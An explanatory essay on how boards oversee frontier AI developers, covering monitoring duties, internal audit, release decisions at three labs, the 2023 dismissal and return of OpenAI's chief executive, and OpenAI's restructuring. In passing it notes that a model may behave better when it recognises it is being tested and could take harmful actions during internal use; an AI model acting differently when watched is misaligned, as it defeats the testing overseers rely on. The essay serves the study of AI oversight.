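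For a public benefit corporation, the duty to monitor may matter more than the duty to balance interests. Delaware treats a conscious failure to monitor as bad faith, so a company's charter cannot excuse directors from paying damages for it. The minimum shareholding required for suits over balancing probably does not apply to suits over monitoring. In the monitoring suit over Boeing, one of the two lead plaintiffs held only about 9,165 shares.

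But the duty protects the company, not the people its products harm. Zurn acknowledged that it might seem callous to treat Boeing and its shareholders as victims alongside the dead. If a model helped criminals but its developer lost nothing as a result, shareholders would have no loss to sue over, even if the board had known very little.

### What good oversight would take

A board could satisfy the courts and still oversee AI badly. Many of Boeing's directors were political insiders or executives with financial expertise, and a retired director said the board had no tools for overseeing safety. An AI developer needs at least a few directors who can tell a good safety test from a weak one. They should know, for example, that connecting a model to other software may give it dangerous abilities, and that a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

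Directors also need time. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. If a board meets four times a year, a model can go from worrying test results to public release between two meetings. The board therefore in practice needs a small staff of its own to follow events, and a budget for outside experts that is not under management's control.

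A board should have explicit authority to delay a release. The power to dismiss the chief executive is a crude substitute, because few directors would throw a company into crisis over one doubtful test result. But it does make an order to delay credible, since a chief executive who ignored the order could lose the job. Control over releases does not cover the period when only the company's own staff use a model. Gomez and colleagues warn that during this period someone could steal or misuse the model, or the model itself could take harmful actions, and outside checks rarely cover this period.

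### Internal audit

Internal audit is a team that checks whether a company's risk controls work and reports to the board instead of to management. Schuett places it in the Three Lines Model, a common way of dividing responsibility for risk. The people who build and sell the product manage its risks, and specialists in areas such as security and compliance support and challenge them. Internal auditors do neither, and tell the board whether the arrangement is sound. If a chief risk officer reports that an AI model is safe, the head of audit might report that the method behind that conclusion is flawed.

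At an AI developer, internal auditors could ask which dangerous capabilities the company has not tested for and challenge optimistic interpretations of test results from people who want to launch. They could also attend meetings to see whether staff follow the company's safety framework (its published policy on testing for dangerous capabilities and responding to them) or treat it as a formality. Engineers who feared retaliation could take their concerns to them. Schuett found no public evidence that leading developers had an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee.

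Gomez and colleagues compare what such a team might examine. Auditing the models gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it requires scarce specialists, and the results soon go out of date as people find new ways around safeguards. Auditing governance, such as who can escalate a concern and who can override it, is cheaper, and the findings last longer. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists, because this lets the company limit access to its most sensitive information while preserving some independence. In late 2025 they found little evidence that any such audits covered how developers were governed, rather than only particular technical claims. The European code requires signatories to assign responsibility for this kind of assurance and report the results to the board, but lets them choose who does the work.

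Schuett cites studies from other industries that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, though the link may partly reflect that well-run companies hire good auditors. He also warns that audit slows work down and that senior managers can capture it. Boeing's corporate audit group based its annual plans on a company-wide review of risks, but the plans concentrated on production and finance. An audit team at an AI developer could similarly easily spend its year on expenses and data protection unless the directors who approve its plan insist that it cover safety.

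In 2023 Schuett and other researchers asked 92 specialists from AI labs, universities and civil society how far they agreed with 50 statements about what labs should do, including one on internal audit. Fifty-one replied, and their average response to every statement was agreement. About 98% agreed that labs should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, commission outside audits of models, restrict unsafe uses, and have people try to break their safeguards. Respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, so the survey is better evidence of what experts thought reasonable in 2023 than of what a company would sacrifice revenue to do.

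### Who decides on a release?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish safety frameworks, and each assigns the decision to release a model differently.

At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews a report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It then judges how much risk remains and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy (OpenAI, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*). Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can accept or reject this advice. The chief executive, or someone designated to decide, makes the final decision (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

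The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees these decisions. OpenAI (2025) told governments that the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can now halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The framework also promises the committee "visibility into processes" and lets it demand reports. That wording sets no deadline before release for showing the committee the evidence, so its oversight depends heavily on whether its members ask for that evidence.

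Anthropic builds its process around Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, company experts draft each report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who administers the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust "promptly" after approving the report.

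Anthropic may believe that AI systems like its own pose a high risk but want to proceed partly because rivals' models would pose much of that risk anyway. If this reasoning plays "a major role" in the decision, both the board and the Trust must instead approve the report. This requirement provides a check on the decisions that most need one, but the policy does not specify who determines whether the role is major, so the two executives may in practice decide whether they need anyone's approval. It also sets no deadline for "promptly" and no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them.

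Anthropic does not issue a Risk Report with every release. Between reports, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployment decisions, and Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. The policy does not require anyone to tell the directors before an ordinary release. The directors can have a model withdrawn afterwards, but that does not undo what people have already done with it. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, did not recall seeing an explicit mandate in Anthropic's prospectus to defer to the board on such decisions.

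Anthropic's directors have other sources of information. They receive quarterly updates on reports that staff may have broken the policy, and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. Staff can take complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to a director. The Trust receives regular briefings and can request an outside review of a Risk Report. Without such a request, Anthropic must commission a review only if it has significantly redacted a report on a "highly capable" model, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes as a very high bar.

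Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is less clear on this point. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company policies, an "appropriate corporate governance body" must approve a safety case before general release, meaning a structured argument that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticized an earlier version for using similar wording without making clear whether such bodies only advise. The April 2026 version added a section on governance, but *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls that section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

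| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assessment | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Report by internal experts | Safety case |
| Advice | Safety Advisory Group | Comments from colleagues and usually from outsiders | Expert launch reviews across Google |
| Decision | Chief executive or a designated person | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "Appropriate corporate governance body" |
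| Role of the board | Its safety committee can demand reports and halt a release | Hears afterwards; must approve if comparison with rivals plays a major role | No substantial role found in the 2025 evaluation |
| What the public sees | Test findings with each frontier release | Risk Reports, and analyses of much more capable models | Model cards, which describe a model and its intended use |

The 2025 evaluation compared the frameworks of twelve developers. For oversight by a board-level risk committee, OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90%, Anthropic 25%, and the other nine 10% or less. Anthropic was the only developer with a clear additional oversight body outside its board. The evaluation predates Anthropic's current policy, and it scored what companies had written, so a company could score highly even if its committee never used its powers.

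### Independence and expertise

The people who best understand frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them, and may still own shares or have close friends there. A board that excludes them all could lack the knowledge to question what engineers and managers tell it, as Boeing's did. But if they are chosen carelessly, the board could end up with directors who share management's assumptions or would profit from a launch.

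Anthropic's policy requires its outside reviewers to be both expert and independent. They must have significant experience of testing for dangerous capabilities and know how such tests can mislead. They must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there, and their income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. A board could use much the same standard for its own advisers. It might also apply a version of it to directors, though seats are harder to fill when the pool of experts is small.

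OpenAI has tried to combine the two qualities. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, chairs the safety committee and sits only on the nonprofit's board. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined that board in September 2026 and attends the business's board meetings as a non-voting observer. But many directors sit on both boards, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker quotes, thinks it is hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

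A director's past employment at the company seems less worrying than a current financial stake in it. A former employee may be too generous to old colleagues, but may also know which questions they would rather avoid. A shareholder, by contrast, has a financial reason to approve every launch. Not every director needs to be a specialist, as long as the non-specialists can hire experts they choose themselves and hear directly from the safety team. If the chief executive picks the experts, even directors with no ties to the company may hear only management's view.

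## What did the 2023 dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive show?

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Four days later it agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. A board meant to protect a company's mission does so mainly through its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, and this is the best-documented case of such a board using that power at an AI company.

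### OpenAI's structure in November 2023

In 2019 the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., had set up a capped-profit subsidiary to raise capital. Investors and staff could earn returns up to a limit, and anything beyond it would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board governed the whole organisation, and its independent directors held no equity, according to the board's announcement of the dismissal (OpenAI, 2023).

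Microsoft was by far the largest investor. Its investment eventually reached $13 billion, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), but it had no seat on the board. Many employees had equity, but they had no vote either.

Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI. They were Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. Three directors had left earlier that year, and the board had not replaced them.

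Those departures mattered because Sutskever thought removing Altman was impossible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a partial record of his sworn evidence from October 2025. He had considered it for at least a year. The bylaws let a majority remove any director by written consent, without notice or a meeting, so four votes were enough.

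### From Friday to Tuesday

On Thursday 16 November Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) uses trial exhibits to reconstruct much of what followed.

The directors told Altman that he was dismissed in a video call on Friday, minutes before they announced it publicly. Their statement said, without giving examples, that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay as president. He resigned within hours. Three researchers left too, including the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later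 testified that he had known nothing in advance, Courthouse News reported.

By Saturday Microsoft had a plan to absorb OpenAI's leaders and much of its staff, according to The American Bazaar. The directors discussed resigning and letting Altman return, but reached no agreement. That weekend they also spoke with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he opposed the idea, that the other directors were more open to it, and that the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

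On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. The board announced that it stood by its decision. It replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with OpenAI's third chief executive in three days, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch.

On Monday Microsoft said that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group there, and it offered to hire the rest of OpenAI's staff. Employees sent the board a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resigned. By a widely reported count, 745 of the company's 770 employees (about 97%) signed, though Field puts the number above 750. Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

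At the time of the dismissal, the investment firm Thrive Capital was due to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The crisis put the deal in doubt, but it went ahead after Altman returned.

The two sides settled on Tuesday 21 November. Altman would return as chief executive, but neither he nor Brockman would regain his board seat, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new members joined him: Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive who became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. In messages to staff soon afterwards, Altman and Taylor thanked employees for their loyalty, and Altman wrote that the company had lost no employees or customers.

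### What the law firm found

In December Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, but not the full report.

WilmerHale found that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, and that the board's public statement accurately described its reasons. It also found that the board did not act out of concern about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or the company's statements to investors and customers.

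The review criticised the directors for dismissing Altman on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, investigating fully or giving him a chance to respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. WilmerHale concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024).

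Altman then rejoined the board, which also added three outside directors, a whistleblower hotline and a stronger policy on conflicts of interest.

The summary is useful evidence, partly because it includes findings that favour each side. But the two directors who oversaw the review had joined the board in the settlement that brought Altman back. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence. Shivon Zilis, who had left the board earlier in 2023 and has close personal and business ties to Elon Musk, complained at trial that the public never learned what had really happened (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Without the report, outsiders cannot tell which allegations WilmerHale believed.

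The conclusion "did not mandate removal" is also narrow, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it is not obliged to dismiss. According to Piedmont Exedra, David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance who testified for Musk, described a lower standard, under which a board may dismiss a chief executive who it determines is not advancing the mission.

### The board's reasons, and Altman's reply

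The directors said very little in public at the time. Most of the detail comes from Toner's later interviews and from *Musk v. Altman*, a suit over OpenAI's turn towards profit. The court dismissed the suit after a trial in spring 2026, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

Toner's main complaint was that Altman had for years made it hard for directors to do their job by withholding and misrepresenting information (Fortune, 2024). She testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter, and that this didn't surprise her because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Zilis, a director at the time, recalled that the whole board had "voiced extreme concern" about the launch (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Other complaints concerned Altman's ownership of OpenAI's startup fund and what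 he had told directors about the company's safety processes.

The directors acted on evidence from inside management. Sutskever came to Toner with concerns in 2023, and the independent directors asked him for supporting material. He sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever sent the memo using a form of disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about removing him, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

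Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite. But she described her concerns as "completely management related", and she had wanted him to stay. A former director who voted for the dismissal spoke of a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*).

Altman rejected all this. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, according to California Insider, and he said he felt bad about the misunderstandings. Under cross-examination he attributed the dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. He also told the jury he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). OpenAI's lawyers focused on the evidence behind the memo and got Sutskever to say how much of it was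 second-hand.

Toner has agreed with WilmerHale that the dismissal was about trust and not AI safety (Fortune (2023)). But it still had a bearing on safety, because directors can't oversee the risks if they can't believe the chief executive. In his memo, for example, Sutskever accused Altman of misleading Murati about whether a senior company lawyer, Jason Kwon, thought GPT-4 Turbo needed to go through OpenAI's internal safety board. If this disputed accusation is true, Altman lied about a safety check. But Sutskever had not asked Kwon, and he admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the check.

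### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes formal authority, the legal right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what gets decided. In their model, real authority depends on information.

Suppose a board has the right to choose among projects, and that it learns enough to judge them with probability *E*. A chief executive learns enough with probability *e*. An informed board picks the project it prefers. An uninformed board accepts an informed chief executive's proposal, as long as their interests are close enough that this beats doing nothing. The chief executive therefore makes the choice with probability

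(1 − *E*)*e*

Suppose, for illustration, that a board has a 20% chance of knowing enough to make a decision and the chief executive has a 90% chance. The chief executive will then be informed when the board isn't, and so make the decision without any formal right to, 72% of the time. OpenAI's board before the autumn of 2023 seems to have been in much the same position. It had the power to delay ChatGPT, but a director who learned of the launch on Twitter was too late to use it. Sutskever and Murati then gave the board more information, and it used its formal right to dismiss the chief executive.

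In the model, an informed board's decision takes effect. At OpenAI it did not, because it depended on hundreds of employees continuing to work under a new chief executive, and they could refuse. Real authority in a wider sense includes this practical ability to make a decision hold. There are at least three explanations of why the board lacked this ability, and they have different implications for anyone designing a board.

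### Did the board lack the means to enforce its decision?

On this reading, the directors had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive but lacked the practical power to make the decision last. OpenAI's value lay largely in its researchers and engineers, and no charter could make them stay. A researcher who resigned alone in protest would have given up colleagues, computing power and possibly a lot of money. Microsoft's offer removed most of those losses by letting everyone move together to a company with the money and computers to continue their work.

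The offer also undermined the board's most drastic option, which was to let OpenAI close. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, in effect, that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. That isn't absurd for a charity whose directors owe their duty to a purpose, since closing a dangerous business could serve humanity better than running it. (An OpenAI lawyer told Toner that if the dismissal brought the company down, she would breach her fiduciary duties by not resigning. That claim looks doubtful for the same reason.) But closing OpenAI would have moved its staff and their work to Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority.

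According to a report carried by Sarkariforms, Rosie Campbell, an employee who cared about safety, told the jury that she signed the letter because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft. She said she thought Microsoft was even less likely to be devoted to safety.

Employees also had a financial reason to sign the letter. The pending sale would have let them sell shares at a high price, and many must have worried about losing that chance. Nobody can say how many signed for that reason. Sutskever held a stake that was worth about $7 billion by May 2026, according to Reuters, but he testified that losing equity had not concerned him that weekend. He said he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed. Still, he was the only one of the four directors to sign the letter, and the other three held no equity.

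Some facts fit this reading less well. People can sign a letter threatening to quit without meaning to do it, especially when nearly all their colleagues have signed. The board gave in before anyone had to choose, so far fewer than 745 people might have left. The board's formal authority also gave it some bargaining power, because nobody else could remove the directors and Altman needed their agreement to return. They used it to obtain an investigation, keep one existing director on the board and keep Altman off it, though he rejoined within four months.

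Microsoft's role is also disputed. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Nadella denied demanding Altman's return and said he had tried to stabilise OpenAI. One of Musk's lawyers called him instrumental in Altman's return. Field quotes texts in which Altman said he and Nadella had told D'Angelo that one proposed arrangement "doesn't work". Microsoft may not have needed to demand anything, because it was offering every OpenAI employee a job.

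### Did the board lose because it did not explain itself?

The directors might have kept enough staff if they had made a better case. They had a 52-page memo but explained the dismissal to the public in one vague sentence. On Sunday they added that Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined their supervision, but gave no example. Nadella could not get clear answers from directors either, and called the affair "amateur city". Employees had to decide whether to side with the directors against a leader they knew, without being told specifically what he was accused of.

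The directors did not prepare for this because they did not expect it. Sutskever had thought that employees would not "feel strongly either way". The board was also counting on Murati, whose complaints had done much to persuade it. Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team how her complaints had influenced the board, and that she wanted the board to legitimise the decision before she would serve. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and did not realise that her own choice would determine the outcome.

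Murati says that the board's process was neither transparent nor trustworthy and that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. If she had told the staff on Friday what she had told Sutskever, fewer of them would probably have signed.

Yet Murati is also the best evidence against this account. She had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, and by early Monday, according to her text to him, the directors had walked her through "all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. The full explanation did not persuade her, and a few lines later she was hoping that Nadella could "help undo this". An explanation would also not have changed Campbell's reason for signing or an employee's interest in the share sale.

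Better communication would probably have reduced the revolt without ending it. That reduction could still have mattered, because a board might survive losing a third of the staff but not the threat of losing 97%.

### Did staff and investors rightly stop a poor decision?

A more favorable view of the revolt is that people with a stake in OpenAI caught a serious mistake by inexperienced directors. The criticisms in WilmerHale's review support this view, as does Sutskever's deposition. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. His memo repeated claims that Altman and Brockman had been forced out of earlier jobs. He had heard these claims from Murati and had not checked them. The memo also suggested people the directors could talk to, but he knew of no discussion of doing so. He said "It didn't occur to me" when asked why he had not spoken to several people the memo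 named.

In their letter, staff also criticized the process and the board's second change of chief executive within two days. Even without knowing whether Altman had lied, employees could see that the directors had no workable plan for running the company without him.

But a board can reach a correct conclusion through a bad process. Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley all later testified that Altman had lied, misled or deceived, according to The Mendocino Voice's summary of Altman's cross-examination. Some of them have reasons to defend what they did in 2023, and Sutskever and Murati now run competing companies. Even so, two directors and two senior executives rarely agree on this about a chief executive. When a lawyer asked Sutskever whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said he had not, and added that he had learned the importance of first-hand knowledge.

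OpenAI's staff could not have judged the dismissal on its merits, because the board had not told them its reasons. With the same shares and the same offer from Microsoft, they might well have revolted against a careful dismissal too. Staff pressure is a useful check only if it is weaker against good decisions than against bad ones, and one episode cannot show that.

The evidence best supports the view that the board lacked the means to make its decision hold, and that its silence made a weak position much worse. The criticisms of the process are mostly right, but they better explain why the dismissal deserved resistance than why the resistance succeeded. This conclusion is only probable, because the task was hard and the directors prepared poorly, so nobody knows how a well-prepared board would have done. Stokel-Walker observes that the precise dynamics are still in dispute three years later.

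### What a better-prepared board could have done

The easiest improvement would have been to act a year earlier, when directors learned of ChatGPT's release from social media. They could have ordered management to notify them of major launches in writing, and treated another failure to do so as grounds for discipline. The board would then have had a clear record rather than a general impression. It could also have filled its empty seats with people who had run a large organisation or replaced a chief executive, although new directors friendly to Altman might have ended the majority against him.

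Once Sutskever had sent the memo, the directors could have hired outside lawyers to interview the people it named. Sutskever's fear that Altman would find out and stop the discussions did constrain them, but they could have put Altman on leave, announced an independent inquiry and let him answer the allegations. Staff would still have been angry, but a mass resignation is harder to organise against an investigation than against a dismissal, and Altman later accepted an investigation anyway.

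The board also needed a successor who would defend the decision in public. Before the vote, it should have asked Murati directly whether she would tell staff about her own complaints. If she had refused, the directors would have learned on Thursday, rather than over the weekend, that she would not do so, and could have waited. They could also have given staff two or three verified examples that did not expose a source.

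The directors could have told Microsoft a few hours in advance. That would have risked a leak, but it might have given them some time before Nadella made any offer. They could also have called Thrive Capital and told employees that they wanted the share sale to go ahead, though they could not have promised that it would, since the buyers were free to withdraw.

None of these steps would have prevented Microsoft from hiring OpenAI's staff. The directors could not have prevented it through employment contracts either, because California law makes agreements not to work for a competitor largely unenforceable. They might have negotiated some protection when Microsoft was investing, such as a limit on recruiting whole teams, but competition law restricts such agreements and Microsoft had little reason to accept one. Otherwise, the board's best protection would have been employees who knew the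 directors and had some reason to trust them. By Sutskever's account, Toner and McCauley came to the offices only occasionally. Most of the people who signed the letter had probably never spoken to either of them.

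## How does OpenAI's nonprofit control its business, and has the control worked?

In December 2024, about a year after its board dismissed and reinstated Sam Altman, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. A new public benefit corporation would have run the company, and the nonprofit would have hired staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. But in the restructuring that OpenAI completed on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the business's directors, and one of its committees can block decisions that affect safety.

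### How the nonprofit stayed in charge

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review of OpenAI's recapitalization plan on 9 October 2024, after news of the plan came out. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, investigated separately.

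Not For Private Gain sent both attorneys general an open letter in April 2025. The group's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argues that the plan would have left the nonprofit with only the votes of a minority shareholder. It also argues that the business's directors would at best have had to balance the mission against profit, and that the attorneys general would have lost nearly all their oversight of the business, leaving only shareholders able to go to court.

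On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Jennings's office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. In the same announcement, OpenAI made clear that it would remove the caps on investors' profits. The nonprofit therefore gave up its claim to all profits above the caps, which might have been its most valuable asset.

| | Before the restructuring | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
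| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mission and profit | The mission came first | Directors balance the two, at best | Only the mission counts in safety and security decisions; elsewhere directors balance |
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the whole enterprise | Votes of a minority shareholder | Appoints and can remove directors; can veto safety and security decisions |
| Artificial general intelligence, once built | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No special role | No special role beyond the powers above |
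| Nonprofit's stake | About 2% (reported November 2023), plus all profit above the caps | About $30 billion (reported January 2025) | 26%, about $130 billion (October 2025), plus a right to more shares |

Not For Private Gain judged the outcome a substantial improvement on the plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. It also thought the attorneys general might now supervise OpenAI more closely than under the old structure, when they had broad powers over the nonprofit but didn't have to use them. OpenAI now has to meet with them and report to them on a schedule.

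### The terms of the restructuring agreements

The restructuring agreements are a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) and a similar statement from Delaware. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions in them. In return for the concessions, neither state objected to the restructuring.

The Foundation holds Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the business's directors and also let it remove them. The business needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets, issue more Class N shares or (with an exception for acquisitions) create other stock that votes on directors. The other shareholders can change the board only by removing directors, which takes a two-thirds vote of shareholders. They cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and the Foundation would choose the replacements.

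The most unusual term in OpenAI's charter requires directors to consider only the mission when they make safety and security decisions, instead of balancing it against shareholders' financial interests as usual. In the earlier example, where a board must choose between launching a model worth $1 billion a quarter and testing it for three more months, OpenAI's directors could not treat the lost revenue as a reason to launch. They could still argue that the revenue would pay for safety research, or that waiting would let a more careless rival take the lead, because those are arguments about the mission. So a director who wants to launch cannot openly appeal to profit, but will often be able to find another reason.

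The rule on safety and security decisions covers everything the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) decides, but OpenAI has not explained publicly what else it covers. A model release clearly counts, a contract with the Pentagon might, and lobbying against a safety law probably doesn't.

The SSC can halt releases, and a contract between the Foundation and the business also gives it an "effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security. The committee's authority covers the development of models as well as their deployment, so in principle it can step in while a model is still in training or testing. But neither the contract nor the 2024 board resolution that defines that authority is public.

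The SSC's chair cannot be a director of the business but may attend every meeting of its board, and receives whatever safety information the directors receive. If management keeps a problem from the directors, the chair will not learn of it through this right. The Foundation has a remedy, because the agreement requires the business to give it, free of charge, the staff and technology it reasonably needs for its mission. The Foundation's board decides any disagreement about what is reasonable.

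OpenAI has several continuing duties to the attorneys general. Senior executives must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's strategy committee twice a year. The business must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The Foundation must also give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the business's mission or a material reduction in its Class N rights, and it must pay for any experts California hires to review the proposal. The notice requirement doesn't give the attorneys general a veto, so one who objected to a proposal would have three weeks to persuade OpenAI to drop it or go to court.

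Neither side can end the California memorandum alone, and a court in San Francisco hears any disputes. In this respect it is much stronger than an ordinary company policy, which management can rewrite whenever it likes. Its weakness is that the terms on appointing directors and approving changes last only while the Foundation holds its Class N shares, and the memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give those shares up. Nearly all of that board's members also sit on the board of the business.

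### What the Foundation owns

The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026) valued it at close to $200 billion in September 2026. The Foundation also has a warrant that will give it more shares if the business's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI calls the additional equity "significant" but has not disclosed the amount. The October 2025 figures imply that the whole business was worth about $500 billion, so if it issued no new shares, it would have to reach about $5 trillion for the Foundation to receive the additional equity.

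The warrant is awkward for a safety overseer to hold. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that it rewards speed and might bias the SSC's decisions about releases. The problem is smaller than it would be if the directors held shares personally, because they would not receive the money themselves.

The Foundation has spent little of its wealth so far. It has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but has set no timetable. In March 2026 it made its first full-time hires and announced that it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year. That is about 0.5% of the stake's September value, whereas American law would require a private foundation to spend 5%, or about $10 billion. A slow start is not very surprising in a charity whose wealth is mostly shares in one unlisted company, but it is odd given Altman's expectation that OpenAI would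 have what he'd call artificial general intelligence, at least internally, by the end of 2026.

### What *Musk v. Altman* settled

Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024 and told the court that Altman "stole a charity". He accused Altman and Greg Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), he wanted the court to dismantle the for-profit business, remove both men from their posts and return up to $150 billion to the nonprofit.

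Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI had turned the nonprofit into a shell by moving its staff and intellectual property into the business. They also argued that the company gave up its commitments to safety and to publishing its technology openly after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had supported creating a for-profit arm and was now trying to hurt a competitor of his own company, xAI. They added that he had donated without conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce.

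On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, so it did not choose between these accounts. It found that he knew about the conduct before 5 August 2021, more than three years before he filed (Swift and Miller, 2026, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*). The jury was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, agreed with it and dismissed the case. Musk's lawyer promised an appeal, though the judge suggested that it might be difficult to win (Fortune, 2026).

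The case therefore settled almost nothing about charitable assets. No court has decided whether the early donations created a charitable trust, or whether OpenAI breached one by moving staff and technology into the business. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jury also did not consider the claim against Microsoft, or OpenAI's defence that Musk's attempts to hire away its employees should count against him. An appeal confined to the time limit would not settle these questions either. The trial did produce sworn evidence about how the nonprofit had been using its powers.

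### Two delays

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified on 12 May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. He said the committee had also delayed releases on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that management had not pushed back.

Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that the Foundation's control is more than formal. He was under oath, and his account is specific enough that other people at OpenAI could contradict it. But he chairs the committee, and he was testifying at a trial where OpenAI had an interest in showing that the nonprofit was more than a shell. The testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes does not identify the models or the reasons for the delays, and the length of the delays is unknown. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect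 the committee's authority, or equally that the committee asked for only a few days when such a delay would do little harm to the business. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC has ever held back a valuable model for months while a rival was about to launch, which would be a much harder test of its authority.

### One set of directors, two boards

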